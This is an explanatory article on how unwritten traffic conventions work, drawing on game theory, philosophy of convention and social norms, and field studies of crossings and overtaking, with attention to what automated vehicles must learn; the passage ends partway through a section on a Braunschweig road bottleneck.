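# How AI agents can learn and signal unwritten conventions among people

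## What an unwritten convention is

An unwritten convention is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, although a different pattern would have worked as well. Nobody needs to have agreed on it or written it down. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians rely on such conventions to settle who goes first where signs and laws don't. Philosophers and economists study conventions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The subject now has a practical side because of AI agents, programs that choose their own actions, and especially because of self-driving cars. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* that the informal rules of the road seem to differ between regions and even between situations, which makes them hard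 for an automated vehicle to adopt.

### Two cars at a narrowing

Two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a street where parked cars leave room for only one vehicle, and no sign gives either priority. Each can go (keep up speed and enter the gap) or yield (slow down and let the other through). If one goes and the other yields, both get through and the one who yielded loses a few seconds. If both yield, they still have to settle who goes first. If both go, they crash, or brake hard and block each other. Sugden (2005), in *Coordination*, ranks the outcomes in this order for two drivers approaching a crossroads. The payoffs below are invented to fit that ranking, with A's listed first in each cell.

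| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes** | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |

If B yields, A does better to go (2 rather than 0). If B goes, A does better to yield (1 rather than −10). The same holds for B, so two combinations are stable: A goes and B yields, or B goes and A yields. Game theorists call each one a strict Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switched alone would do worse.

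The table stays the same if we swap the names A and B, so any argument from the payoffs that A should go applies equally to B. Even two perfectly rational drivers who knew the table would not know which of them should go.

They could leave it to chance. If each driver goes with probability 2/13, neither can gain by changing that probability. This third equilibrium does treat them alike, but it works badly. Both drivers wait in about 72% of encounters, both go in about 2%, and one goes while the other waits in only 26%. The average payoff is 0.15, whereas a driver who always gave way to someone who always went would get 1. Neither driver has a reason to keep to these odds either, because going and waiting have the same average payoff against an opponent who uses them.

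A needs a well-founded belief about whether B will yield. Let p be A's confidence that B will. Going is worth 2p − 10(1 − p) and yielding is worth 1 − p, so A should go only if p exceeds 11/13, or about 85%. If the crash is worth −100 instead of −10, the threshold rises to 98%. Drivers have to be surer when the collision would be worse, and two drivers who are each only fairly sure the other will yield will both wait.

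### How expectations select a solution

The standard account of how people get out of this difficulty comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis wanted to explain language. Words seem to get their meanings by convention, but people could hardly have agreed on their first language without already having one to agree in. He therefore needed an account of convention that didn't depend on agreement, and he based it on what he called coordination problems. One of his examples has nearly the same structure as the narrowing. A telephone call is cut off, and the two people are reconnected only if one calls back while the other waits.

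In a coordination problem, the parties' interests mostly coincide and there are at least two of what Lewis calls coordination equilibria. In a coordination equilibrium, nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, had acted differently. At the narrowing, one such equilibrium is for A to go and B to yield. B has to wait, but has no reason to wish that A had held back, because then both would be waiting.

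This separates the narrowing from the game of chicken, in which a driver who swerves would have preferred that the other swerve too. But a driver who enjoys a stand-off, or expects to win it, prefers both drivers yielding to yielding alone, so for that driver the narrowing is a game of chicken. According to the entry *Convention* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007), Sugden and others have argued that conventions can also arise in chicken. Lewis's definition may therefore be too strict, but the narrowing meets it as long as both drivers mainly want to get through.

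Lewis's answer to the selection problem is that people reach one equilibrium rather than another because their expectations match. A goes expecting B to yield, and B yields expecting A to go. A's expectation may rest on what A thinks B expects of A, and so on, though Lewis doubts that people often get beyond the fourth step. These expectations can come from agreement, or from salience, where one solution stands out to everybody. In traffic, the most important source is precedent, where people repeat what worked last time and expect others to do the same.

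A single precedent can be read in more than one way, as Lewis shows with a telephone example. Suppose that yesterday I called you, the line went dead, and I called back. Today you called me and the line goes dead. I could call back because I did so yesterday, or you could because yesterday the original caller did. Similarly, at the narrowing, perhaps the car that went first yesterday was nearer to the gap, larger than the other car, and coming downhill. An observer cannot tell from one encounter which of these mattered, but can from several that differ in the right respects, so Lewis prefers many precedents to one. The drivers need not even have seen the same encounters. Someone who has driven all over the United States and always met traffic on the right can infer that an approaching stranger has had much the same experience.

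The full definition runs as follows. Take a population and a situation that keeps recurring in it. A regularity is a convention there if

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform;
5. everyone would equally prefer general conformity to some rival regularity, incompatible with the first, if at least all but one followed that one.

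All this must also be common knowledge, which roughly means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Lewis later relaxed "everyone" to "almost everyone". The fifth clause captures the arbitrariness of conventions. The philosopher Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without suspecting that an alternative exists, which seems true of drivers who have never left their own region.

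A convention for the narrowing has to distinguish between the two drivers. "Everybody goes" would fail, but either "the car nearer to the gap goes" or "the car farther from the gap goes" would work. Both rules rely on something outside the payoff table that both drivers can see. A traffic light provides such a signal artificially. If some visible feature favoured each driver half the time, both would average 1.5, ten times what they would get by choosing independently at random. Drivers at a real narrowing may not have such a rule. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario*, an analysis of 100 filmed encounters in Braunschweig, found no informal rule linking the order of passing to the order of arrival. Convention may still affect how drivers there read each other's movements.

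### When others expect it of you

One objection to Lewis's definition is that it mentions only what people do, expect and prefer, and leaves out that they *should* follow the convention. Lewis replied that conventions tend to become norms, because people will reproach or distrust someone they see acting against everyone's preferences, including that person's own. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert answered that a tendency is not enough, since one can imagine rational people who keep to a convention and never blame anyone for breaking it.

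Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), avoids the dispute by distinguishing conventions from social norms according to the expectations they rest on. Empirical expectations are beliefs about what other people will do. Normative expectations are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it only if they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people also need to believe that the others might punish or reward them.

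A queue of cars at a motorway exit is not a coordination problem, because a driver who pushes in at the front can save several minutes while the others wait. Drivers stay in line partly because the others do and partly because they know what the others would think of them otherwise. If they didn't expect that disapproval, many would be tempted to push in. At the narrowing, by contrast, a driver who is sure that the other car is coming through will yield without caring about anyone's opinion.

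A convention needs only empirical expectations, whereas a social norm needs both empirical and normative ones. A convention therefore exists only while people keep to it, but a norm can exist even when people don't follow it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They avoided situations in which the norm of reciprocity would have bound them, without breaking it. A driver who stares straight ahead so as not to notice the car waiting to join may be doing something similar, and a camera recording of only who let whom in would not show the norm.

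The entry *Social Norms* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) distinguishes what people think is right from what they believe others think is right, and reports that often only the second affects behaviour. A survey that tries to measure a norm by asking drivers for their own views on pushing in may therefore predict their driving poorly.

Law differs from conventions and social norms in that an authority writes it down and attaches formal penalties. A legislature can also change a law on a chosen date, which nobody can do with a norm. The duty to stop at a red light is a law, and staying in line at the exit is a social norm. Flashing headlights are an example of a convention with no statute behind it. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of behaviour on the road and lists the flash under two opposite purposes, to announce that one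 will go first and to let the other go first, either of which would work if everyone shared it.

The categories overlap in practice. Driving on the right is a convention in Lewis's sense, but the law also requires it, and people blame whoever breaks it. Bicchieri explains the blame by who is harmed. A trader who uses the wrong hand signal on the stock exchange floor loses only their own deal, but a reckless driver endangers others. Conventions tend to become norms when breaking them puts other people at risk.

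Convention can also conflict with law. Belgian law gives priority at many junctions to the car from the right. In *Right Priority*, Fung describes a version of the rule under which a driver from the right who hesitated lost that priority. Fung reports that many drivers from the left failed to yield, and that the most serious accidents happened where a minor road met a fast major one. Lewis's account suggests how such a practice could sustain itself. A driver on the major road who has mostly seen side-road cars hesitate expects the next one to hesitate too, and keeps up speed. The side-road driver sees a fast car that is not slowing, hesitates, and so gives up the legal right. Each such encounter adds a precedent for the practice and against the law. Fung argues that unclear rules turned a coordination game into chicken. It would take accident data to show how many collisions that explains,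 but a car that entered from the right relying only on the law would clearly be taking a risk.

### Interaction, implicit cues and explicit signals

Expectations can't be observed directly, so researchers who study conventions on the road have to infer them from behaviour. Older safety research looked for traffic conflicts, in which two road users will collide unless one of them changes course. This approach misses most of what happens where a road narrows, because one driver may slow down so early that the two are never on a collision course.

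Markkula and colleagues start instead from the space-sharing conflict, a situation in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. They define an interaction as a situation in which the behaviour of at least two road users can be read as a response to such a conflict between them. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a car drives by at a constant speed, with no sign that the driver noticed, the pedestrian has adapted to the car but the two have not interacted. They would have interacted if the driver had seen the pedestrian and deliberately looked away to show that the car would not stop.

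The definition depends on an observer, and observers may disagree. A driver may see an obvious conflict with a pedestrian who is absorbed in a phone and sees none. The paper defends this dependence by arguing that road users, too, have to act on what they can infer. The drawback for research is that two people who annotate the same film can count different numbers of interactions.

The same framework distinguishes implicit from explicit communication. Implicit communication is behaviour that affects one's own movement or perception and that others can also read as a signal or a request. Braking ahead of the gap is an example, because it slows the car and the other driver can also read it as a signal. Explicit communication, such as a wave, a horn or a text display, signals or requests something without affecting one's own movement or perception. From here on, *implicit cue* means what others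 read from movement itself, and *explicit signal* means an act done only to communicate. Markkula and colleagues also count a visible glance as implicit communication, but an automated vehicle's sensors do not usually turn towards what they detect, so such a vehicle can communicate implicitly only through its movement.

Neither definition requires an intent to communicate, so a moving vehicle cannot avoid giving cues. For example, a car that brakes for a pothole just before the narrowing gives the same cue as one that brakes to yield, and the oncoming driver may well set off.

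### What an agent has to do

An agent that reaches the narrowing has to learn which convention drivers follow there. It can't learn this from the payoffs or from self-play (practice against copies of itself), which could settle on either convention with equal success. It needs evidence from the people who use that road, including cases where the nearer car is not the larger one, to tell whether priority depends on distance or size.

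With the payoffs above, the agent should go once it is about 85% sure that the other driver will yield. If it holds out for certainty, it will keep ending up in the "both yield" cell. The other driver faces the same threshold and has only the agent's behaviour to judge by, so the agent has to show what it intends early enough for the other driver to act on it.

An agent also has to recognise when a convention does not apply. Conventions and norms cover types of situation, and an ambulance or a road worker directing traffic changes the situation. Exceptions are harder to recognise when the situation looks ordinary. The driver opposite may be a visitor who is used to different conventions, or may not have seen the agent's car. In either case, that driver lacks the expectation the convention depends on.

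## Observing how pedestrians and drivers settle a crossing

A pedestrian at the kerb and the driver of an approaching car have much the same problem as two drivers who meet where the road narrows. But the pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision, and so needs to be surer than the driver before going.

Researchers study how pedestrians and drivers settle a crossing by standing beside the road and recording what both do. Lee and colleagues did so on weekdays in late 2017 at six places without traffic lights. Three were intersections, one each in Leeds, Athens and Munich. The other three, all in Munich, were a traffic island, a zebra crossing and a spot where people jaywalk.

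### How a field count works

Two observers stood far enough away not to influence anyone. They picked the next pedestrian who seemed about to cross while a vehicle was approaching. One observer watched the pedestrian and the other watched the driver. Once the pedestrian was 2 to 5 metres from the road, the observers began describing what they saw into a voice recorder, and after the crossing they filled in a digital form together. At the three intersections, a third researcher then asked the pedestrian to answer a questionnaire.

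The form listed 99 types of event, such as a pedestrian turning their head or a vehicle slowing for other traffic. The researchers merged these into 20 for the analysis. For example, "waved hand", "raised hand sideward" and "raised hand in front" all became "hand gestures". Merging makes rare events easier to count, but it puts a palm raised to stop a car in the same category as a wave of thanks.

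The teams made 989 observations, and the pedestrian and vehicle interacted in 701 of them. In those 701, no driver honked and two flashed their headlights. Of the 475 drivers whose hands the observers could see, 19 (4%) gestured. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, and 89% looked towards the approaching traffic.

### Priority and place

What drivers did with their vehicles varied much more from site to site, as these figures from Lee and colleagues show.

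| Site | Priority | Encounters | Vehicle slowed for pedestrian | Vehicle stopped for pedestrian | Vehicle passed pedestrian | Pedestrian slowed or stopped before crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds intersection | Driver | 200 | 30% | 7% | 76% | 85% |
| Athens intersection | Driver | 211 | 17% | 9% | 39% | 56% |
| Munich intersection | Driver | 107 | 21% | 21% | 50% | 78% |
| Munich traffic island | Driver | 87 | 11% | 10% | 70% | 99% |
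| Munich jaywalking site | Driver | 25 | 0% | 0% | 92% | 96% |
| Munich zebra crossing | Pedestrian | 71 | 73% | 55% | 14% | 66% |

At the zebra crossing, where the law gives pedestrians priority, nearly three-quarters of vehicles slowed for them. At the jaywalking site, no vehicles slowed and about a quarter sped up. All but one of the 25 pedestrians there slowed or stopped before crossing.

Legal priority probably explains much of this contrast, but the two sites differ in other ways. The zebra crossing was beside a shopping centre, and the observers judged about a third of the pedestrians to be over 60. The jaywalking site was near a university, and about three-quarters of the pedestrians were young adults. The jaywalking sample is also small. Even if one driver in ten slowed for jaywalkers, a sample of 25 would contain no such case about 7% of the time.

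At the zebra crossing, 27% of vehicles didn't slow, but only 14% passed the pedestrian. Some of the other drivers who didn't slow probably had no need to brake, so the 27% figure doesn't measure disobedience. Lee and colleagues cite a study in the Czech city of Olomouc in which 36% of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings.

Drivers also behaved differently at sites with the same legal priority. At the five sites where drivers had priority, the share who slowed for the pedestrian ranged from none to 30%. The highest share was in Leeds, but 58% of vehicles there slowed for other traffic, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb often has to work out whether a car is slowing for them or for other traffic.

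Because drivers slowed for pedestrians more often than they stopped, Lee and colleagues suggest that an automated vehicle need not always come to a complete stop. Their counts of driver behavior don't show that pedestrians are comfortable with this, and the earlier studies the paper cites disagree on whether people wait for a full stop before crossing.

### How reliable the counts are

The two observers completed one form together, so nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed. To test the form, Madigan, Lee and Merat had two other people code 50 of the Leeds encounters from rooftop film (*Validating a methodology for understanding pedestrian–vehicle interactions*, 2021). The film coders and the roadside observers agreed on 82% of the possible codes, above the 70% minimum the researchers had set.

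That agreement is weaker than it looks because it counts every box that both teams left empty. The film coders ticked about 16% of the boxes and the roadside observers about 19%, so two teams ticking at random at those rates would agree on about 71% of them.

The two methods also missed different things. The roadside observers more often recorded where people were looking and what a driver was slowing for. The film coders could rewind to get exact timing, but they more often recorded that a pedestrian had kept pace where the roadside observers recorded slowing. Madigan and colleagues think the film was too coarse to show small changes of speed. Both groups recorded very few explicit signals, so that finding doesn't seem to depend on the method.

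The choice of times and roads limits the results more. The teams avoided rush hours because they couldn't follow two particular people through the crowd, so the counts leave out the times when drivers and pedestrians probably have to negotiate most. At all six sites, at least one road also had a 50 km/h speed limit.

The questionnaire asked people which cues they had used to decide it was safe to cross. In Leeds and Athens they chose a larger share of the listed vehicle cues, such as speed and distance, than of the listed driver cues, such as a nod. About half said they had used no driver cues. In Munich the difference was not significant, but only 14 people answered there, too few to conclude that Munich differs.

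### The dispute over eye contact

The form included a code for eye contact, but Lee and colleagues removed it after a pilot because observers couldn't tell with certainty when eye contact had happened. Their roadside counts therefore don't measure how common it was. In the questionnaire, 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross.

Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded film of busy traffic and concluded that eye contact plays no major role. They called explicit communication "rare to non-existent" and found that pedestrians rely mainly on how vehicles move.

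One reason may be that pedestrians can't see the driver's eyes. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of a car taken from 5 to 30 metres away in nine kinds of light. Beforehand, 66% of the participants said they try to make eye contact with drivers when they cross. Yet they answered that they couldn't see where the driver was looking 91% of the time at 15 metres, and 60% of the time even at 5 metres. When they thought they could tell, they were right only 60% of the time.

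AlAdawy and colleagues argue that pedestrians have already decided whether to cross by the time they can see the driver's eyes. A car travelling at 20 mph covers 30 metres in 3.3 seconds, which they consider too short a gap for crossing. But that calculation assumes the car keeps a constant speed. A car that brakes evenly to a stop over the same 30 metres takes 6.7 seconds and spends the last 2.7 of them within 5 metres of the pedestrian. A pedestrian who waits for confirmation from a yielding driver may well have time to look for it, at least in good light.

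*A pedestrian's stare and drivers' stopping behavior* (Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, 2015) reports an experiment with 2,560 drivers at four crossings. When the pedestrian stared at the driver, 67.7% stopped, compared with 55.1% when the pedestrian didn't. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, the researchers suggested that drivers may have taken the stare as an order to stop, or that a moment of contact may have made the two strangers friendlier.

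These results conflict less than they seem to. AlAdawy and colleagues tested whether a pedestrian can see a driver through a windscreen, while Guéguen and colleagues tested whether a driver responds to the stare of a pedestrian, whose face is not behind glass. A pedestrian's stare can therefore influence the driver even if the pedestrian never sees the driver look back.

Onkhar (2025), in *From sight to insight*, studied how a driver's gaze affects pedestrians. In an online experiment, 1,835 people watched animations of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The car's movement had the largest effect, but participants became considerably more willing to cross when the driver began to look at them as the car braked, and less willing when the driver looked away as it pulled off. Onkhar concludes that eye contact is not essential but makes people feel safer,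 especially at short range or when the car's movement is ambiguous. The illusion of eye contact might be enough, since a pedestrian who looks at a dark windscreen and sees the car slow may feel noticed without having seen anyone.

Even with eye-trackers, researchers have to define eye contact. Onkhar fitted a driver and pedestrians with them in a staged crossing and counted eye contact whenever the driver and a pedestrian each looked within 4 degrees of the other's eyes. The margin partly allows for tracker error, but at 15 metres it covers about a metre to either side, so a pedestrian looking at the passenger seat could count as making eye contact with the driver. Onkhar notes that the threshold still needs testing at other distances and in real traffic.

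People also avoid eye contact on purpose. Onkhar describes a survey of 3,857 drivers, some of whom said they pretend not to have seen other drivers in order to go first. When an observer writes "did not look", the person may have been claiming priority rather than failing to pay attention.

### Slow traffic and deadlocks

Explicit signals seem to be more common where traffic is slow and the rules are vague. In *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a similar form in a station car park in Leeds, where vehicles generally moved at less than 25 km/h. In 66 encounters between pedestrians and drivers, 17% of pedestrians and 12% of the drivers visible to observers made hand gestures, about three times the rates on the faster roads. Many of these gestures were thanks, though, which usually come after the two have settled who goes first.

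In the car park, 15 of 23 drivers slowed without stopping when the pedestrian didn't look towards them, compared with only 12 of 43 when the pedestrian did look. The other 31 either kept their speed or stopped completely. Yet looking had no detectable effect on who went first. One explanation is that drivers can commit to going or yielding once they see the pedestrian look, but slow down to keep both options open when they don't know whether the pedestrian has noticed the car. The sample is too small to rule out other explanations, such as pedestrians being more likely to look at cars that aren't slowing.

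The number of pedestrians mattered. Drivers went first in 13 of 48 encounters with a single pedestrian and in none of the 18 with a group. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) notes that it is hard to separate the influence of other pedestrians from that of the situation, since people who cross together may be following each other or responding to the same gap in traffic.

Gestures can be important even when they are rare. Suppose that 2% of encounters reach a deadlock, with both parties stopped, and that a wave resolves every one. An observer would record gestures in only 2% of encounters, but an agent that couldn't understand a wave would get stuck in every deadlock. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites observations in which fewer than 2% of pedestrians used explicit gestures, but argues that gestures become necessary when formal rules can't resolve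 a deadlock. How often gestures are needed for this reason remains unclear, because the site counts average over all encounters, whether or not both parties had stopped.

The share of pedestrians found to communicate explicitly also depends on what counts as communication. Uttley and colleagues cite a study by Rasouli and colleagues in which 15% of pedestrians did so before crossing, counting nods. A study that counted only hand gestures would have found fewer.

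### Observations from outside Europe

Most of these counts come from European cities, and drivers and pedestrians elsewhere may settle crossings differently. Mahdi and colleagues cite a study in Qatar in which drivers yielded 2.8 times as often when a pedestrian gestured to them. If that holds more widely, pedestrians in Leeds or Munich may rarely use an effective signal, perhaps because they can usually cross without it.

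*Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews two video studies from Asia. In Dhaka, Zafri observed 546 pedestrians at six busy intersections. Pedestrians were more likely to run when they crossed alone, when the road was wide, when vehicles were faster or when the intersection had no traffic control. In Nanjing, Zhang and colleagues filmed 319 jaywalkers on two-lane roads and found that people were more likely to rush when a vehicle slowed, stopped or swerved. They may have taken the driver's caution as a chance to cross, or drivers may have slowed because people were already rushing. Either way, an agent that brakes for someone on a similar street should be ready for that person to speed up.

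Newer data sets cover more places but were not designed to measure how often people yield. *NightSteps* (2026) adds crossings after dark, combining film from Amsterdam with YouTube videos from New York, Buenos Aires, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Madrid. *CROWD* (2026), which presents a worldwide collection of dashcam film, warns that people often choose which of these videos to post online, and that some existing collections focus on accidents. A forward-facing dashcam also doesn't film the driver of its own car, so it can't show that driver's side of the exchange.

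*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test for driving models, lists what a driver should do at the same unsignalled crossing in different countries. In Britain, the driver should slow early and stop before the pedestrian steps out, while in China the driver should yield and be ready for someone to cross late. Only field counts could show how well these expectations describe drivers in either country.

### What to record for an agent's designer

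An agent at a crossing has to estimate how likely the other person is to give way, given what it can see at that moment. The overall rate of giving way at the site is only a starting point. The label "slowed for the pedestrian" covers both a driver who eased off 40 metres away and one who braked at the last moment, although the pedestrian would have seen quite different cues. An observer therefore needs to film the encounter and extract both parties' position and speed over time, including when each began to slow, stopped or stepped into the road.

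An observer at the roadside should record what the film is likely to miss, especially gestures, where each person looked and what the driver seemed to be slowing for. Coding the pedestrian's look and the driver's look separately is better than guessing whether their eyes met. Observers must also code "not observable" separately from "none", or every driver hidden by a dark windscreen will be recorded as making no gesture.

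For each explicit signal, the observer should note its apparent meaning, whether both parties had already stopped, and whether the signal came before or after they settled who would go. Mahdi and colleagues sort gestures into stop, go, and thanks or greeting. When they trained a program on body position alone, it had trouble recognising "stop", because people also raise a hand to thank or greet a driver. Adding hand speed raised the program's overall accuracy from 83% to 87%. *Evaluating Strategies for Multimodal Bidirectional Interactions between Pedestrians and AVs* (2026) lists further meanings, including urgency, warnings and requests for help.

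The record should include who went first, how long each party waited and whether both hesitated. It should also note who had legal priority, the road layout, lighting, traffic and number of people waiting. It should describe the pedestrians too, because researchers have found that drivers yield more often to white pedestrians, and a designer who doesn't know whom drivers yielded to could build an agent that copies the bias.

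Observation alone can't always show which cue changed someone's behaviour, because a pedestrian who looks at a car often steps forward at the same time. Researchers can separate the cues by staging the encounter. In *Invisible walls* (2026), a field experiment on footpaths rather than crossings, pairs of actors stood in people's way, and the researchers varied whether the actors looked at each other and whether they talked. When the actors were looking at each other, talking made no detectable difference to how often passers-by walked between them. At a crossing, a researcher could look at drivers without stepping forward, or step forward without looking, and record how drivers respond in each case.

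## Observing how drivers settle an overtaking

In an overtaking, the driver in front faces away from the driver behind and has to check a mirror to find out that anyone wants to pass, whereas a pedestrian and a driver at a crossing can usually see each other coming. Deppermann, Laurier and Mondada (2018), in *Overtaking as an interactional achievement*, call this a double asymmetry. The driver in front has the better view of the road ahead, although the driver behind needs it more. The driver behind knows that an overtaking may be coming, but the driver in front often doesn't.

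### Analysing one encounter at a time

The study uses conversation analysis, a method that sociologists developed for recorded talk. Analysts look at how each speaker responds to the previous one, because the response shows how they understood what was said. Someone who answers "Is that your coat on the floor?" by picking up the coat has taken the question as a request. *On the road* (2019), which introduces a collection of traffic studies, compares road space to the right to speak in a conversation. Road space is often too limited for everyone to use at once, so people have to work out whose turn it is.

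Deppermann and colleagues drew on about 460 hours of video from seven countries, showing both the road and the inside of the car. The recordings cover commuting and other everyday trips, driving lessons, and coaching on a race circuit. More than three-quarters of the hours come from lessons and coaching, which helps the analysts because instructors say aloud what experienced drivers do without comment. The researchers transcribed each episode they analysed, noting to a tenth of a second when someone spoke, looked in a mirror or touched a control.

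### A commuter passes a trailer

In one episode, two commuters on a British country road come up behind a car towing a trailer and have to slow down. The commuter who is driving is talking about a difficult employee. The road bends to the left and, because British traffic keeps left, the vehicle ahead blocks his view of the oncoming lane.

When the road straightens, he moves slightly towards the middle and changes down a gear. He can see two oncoming cars, so he can't overtake yet. His passenger turns, apparently hoping for a fuller reply, but the driver only says "yeah" and leans over to see what is behind the two cars. The table shows what happened next, with times in seconds from the moment he began to pull out, calculated by adding up the intervals in the transcript.

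| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.2 | Driver moves his hand to the wheel |
| −1.8 | First oncoming car passes |
| −1.3 | Driver looks in the rear-view mirror |
| −0.6 | Driver switches on the indicator |
| −0.3 | Second oncoming car passes |
| 0 | Driver pulls out |
| 0.6 | Driver cancels the indicator |
| 5.4 | Driver starts to return to the lane |
| 6.9 | Car is back in its lane |

Neither man mentions the overtaking at any point.

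The driver of the car with the trailer could have seen only part of this, because the hand on the wheel and the lean were hardly visible from outside. In the mirror, the driver could have seen the commuters' car closing in and edging towards the middle, and then its indicator, which came on about half a second before the car moved out. It stayed on for little more than a second, enough for one or two flashes. Deppermann and colleagues say the indicator showed both the driver in front and the second oncoming driver what was about to happen. With so little warning, neither could have done much about it, so the indicator probably served more to confirm the movement than to announce it.

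### Preparing to pass

The commuter pulled out as soon as the second oncoming car had gone by. Deppermann and colleagues suggest that drivers avoid waiting longer than necessary, partly because others may take them for nervous or inattentive. Nothing the commuters say confirms this, but the driving lessons give another reason to be prompt.

On a Swedish dual carriageway, an instructor tells a learner to start overtaking a lorry that is still some way ahead, because otherwise they will get "locked in". The instructor explains that if they had waited a few more seconds, a white car coming up from behind would have blocked them. If a driver hesitates, the drivers further back get to overtake first.

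Another Swedish learner is stuck behind a lorry doing about 90 km/h where the limit is 110. When her instructor asks if she isn't going to overtake, she looks in the mirror as a faster car is coming past. She waits until that car is alongside to switch on her indicator, then changes lanes about four seconds later. If she had signalled earlier, the other driver might have thought she was about to pull out in front of them.

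The driver in front can help at this stage by keeping to the side and not speeding up. In a third Swedish lesson, a learner practises very slow driving on a narrow country road. One car overtakes at once, but the next stays behind. The instructor tells the learner to indicate right so that they can "get rid of him", and the car behind soon overtakes. Its driver may have been about to do so anyway, but the instructor clearly expected the indicator to work as an invitation.

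### During the pass

The driver in front often notices the overtaking only after it has begun. In one lesson, the speed limit rises from 50 to 70 km/h just as a car behind starts to pass. The learner accelerates without looking in the mirror. His instructor, who has been watching the mirror, tells him to look behind him before he speeds up. By the time he looks, the other car is beside him. The instructor then explains the rule that a driver being overtaken should not accelerate and should let the other car go first.

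The learner was doing what the signs allowed. An automated vehicle that set its speed only by the speed limit and the road ahead would make the same mistake, leaving the overtaking driver in the oncoming lane for longer.

On a motorway, where the overtaker doesn't have to use the oncoming lane, the driver in front has much less to do. One British commuter glanced at a car passing him and went on listening to his passenger's story.

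The overtaker has to concentrate hardest at the start. On another trip, the two commuters have swapped roles. The new driver is talking about a woman who is about to begin medical treatment, and he wants to pass a lorry. He stops talking as he reaches for the indicator, gives up the attempt because a van is coming, and starts talking again. He stops again as he pulls out, and picks up his sentence once the overtaking is well under way. Until he drew alongside the lorry, he could still have dropped back if he had seen another vehicle once his view widened.

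Some drivers rely on what another driver can see. On a French road with a middle lane for overtaking in both directions, a driver passed one car and then stayed in the middle lane because a lorry ahead of her was overtaking too. Deppermann and colleagues describe the lorry as a "shield". She took its continued presence in the middle lane as evidence that the lane was clear. She could rely on that evidence only while the lorry stayed there. If it had pulled in to avoid an oncoming car, she might have had very little time to do the same.

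### Returning to the lane and judging the other driver

When the overtaker pulls back in, the driver who is now behind can watch the other car through the windscreen. The overtaker, who had a full view of the other car a few seconds earlier, now has to judge the gap in a mirror. The commuter who passed the trailer looked in his mirror as he moved back, and the transcript doesn't record him indicating. Other drivers stay out to pass more vehicles. A learner on a Swiss motorway switched off her indicator once she was in the left lane, which suggested to anyone behind that she would stay there.

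Experienced drivers seldom talk about an overtaking that goes smoothly. They comment when they think somebody has behaved badly, usually after it is over. In one example from a British city, a pick-up truck accelerates alongside a car fitted with cameras as two lanes leaving a roundabout merge into one. The car's driver doesn't slow down to make room, and the truck's driver brakes and drops in behind her. She tells her passenger that he was trying to "bully his way through" and that he should have done what is "called taking a turn like everybody else".

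She objects to more than the risk of a collision. The truck could have got in front only if she had braked, and its driver couldn't claim to be faster, because both were in the same slow traffic. As with the queue at the motorway exit, she treats her place in line as something others ought to respect. The recording can't show whether the truck's driver thought so too or had misjudged the merge.

People can also be wrong about what the rules entitle them to. In a German driving lesson, a learner signals late that he wants to move left, and a Peugeot in that lane speeds up and passes. "He doesn't react," the instructor says, and later adds that there are such people too. Deppermann and colleagues say the traffic code obliged the Peugeot's driver to give way. But German law lets drivers change lanes only if they endanger nobody, even after signalling, so the instructor's complaint makes more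 sense as one about courtesy.

On the race circuit, a slower driver has a duty to help a faster one pass. A coach notices a faster car behind and tells his driver to brake and put on the indicator. The driver does so, but on the left of the track just before a left-hand bend, where he is in the other car's way. The coach points out that this is not a good place "for him", meaning the driver coming past. Drivers on the circuit take it for granted that the faster car should lose as little speed as possible. In the city, by contrast, the woman in the merging lane felt no obligation to the truck's driver.

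### Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic

A driver overtaking a parked car or another obstacle can meet oncoming traffic, much as in the narrowing game. In *Intersubjectivity and other grounds for action-coordination in an environment of restricted interaction*, Deppermann (2019) found that drivers coordinate in four ways.

- **Relying on shared rules.** Each driver expects the other to follow the traffic code or some other expectation that both take for granted. For example, a driver whose lane is blocked waits, and the oncoming driver counts on it.
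- **Adapting step by step.** Each driver responds to what the other does and anticipates what comes next. One eases off a little, the other keeps going, and the first then slows down properly.
- **Negotiating openly.** The drivers settle the matter through an explicit exchange, such as a wave that the other driver accepts.
- **Adapting unilaterally.** One driver fits in with the other's behaviour without any shared understanding, for example by stopping for someone who hasn't noticed that there is a conflict.

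Unilateral adaptation is a natural fallback for an automated vehicle because it works even if the other driver is distracted or follows a different convention, but a vehicle that relied on it alone would end up waiting for every other driver.

Youssef, Waterson and Plant (2025), in *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!*, object that Deppermann's recordings come from driving lessons, which may show how instructors want people to drive rather than how people normally drive. They asked nine licensed drivers to think aloud while driving their own cars on a route through Southampton, and analysed 175 decision points. Before deciding what to do, drivers judged both the other driver's intention and whether there was a suitable gap to pull into on either side of the road. A driver with nowhere to pull in may be unable to yield, and an oncoming driver who can see this has a reason to wait. But this method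 may also distort normal driving, because talking through each decision may make people drive more deliberately than usual.

The 100 encounters filmed in Braunschweig show drivers adapting step by step in ordinary traffic. Pavement extensions on both sides narrow the road there, and neither direction has priority. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* codes each driver's changes of speed and sideways movements in order, starting 30 metres from the narrowing.

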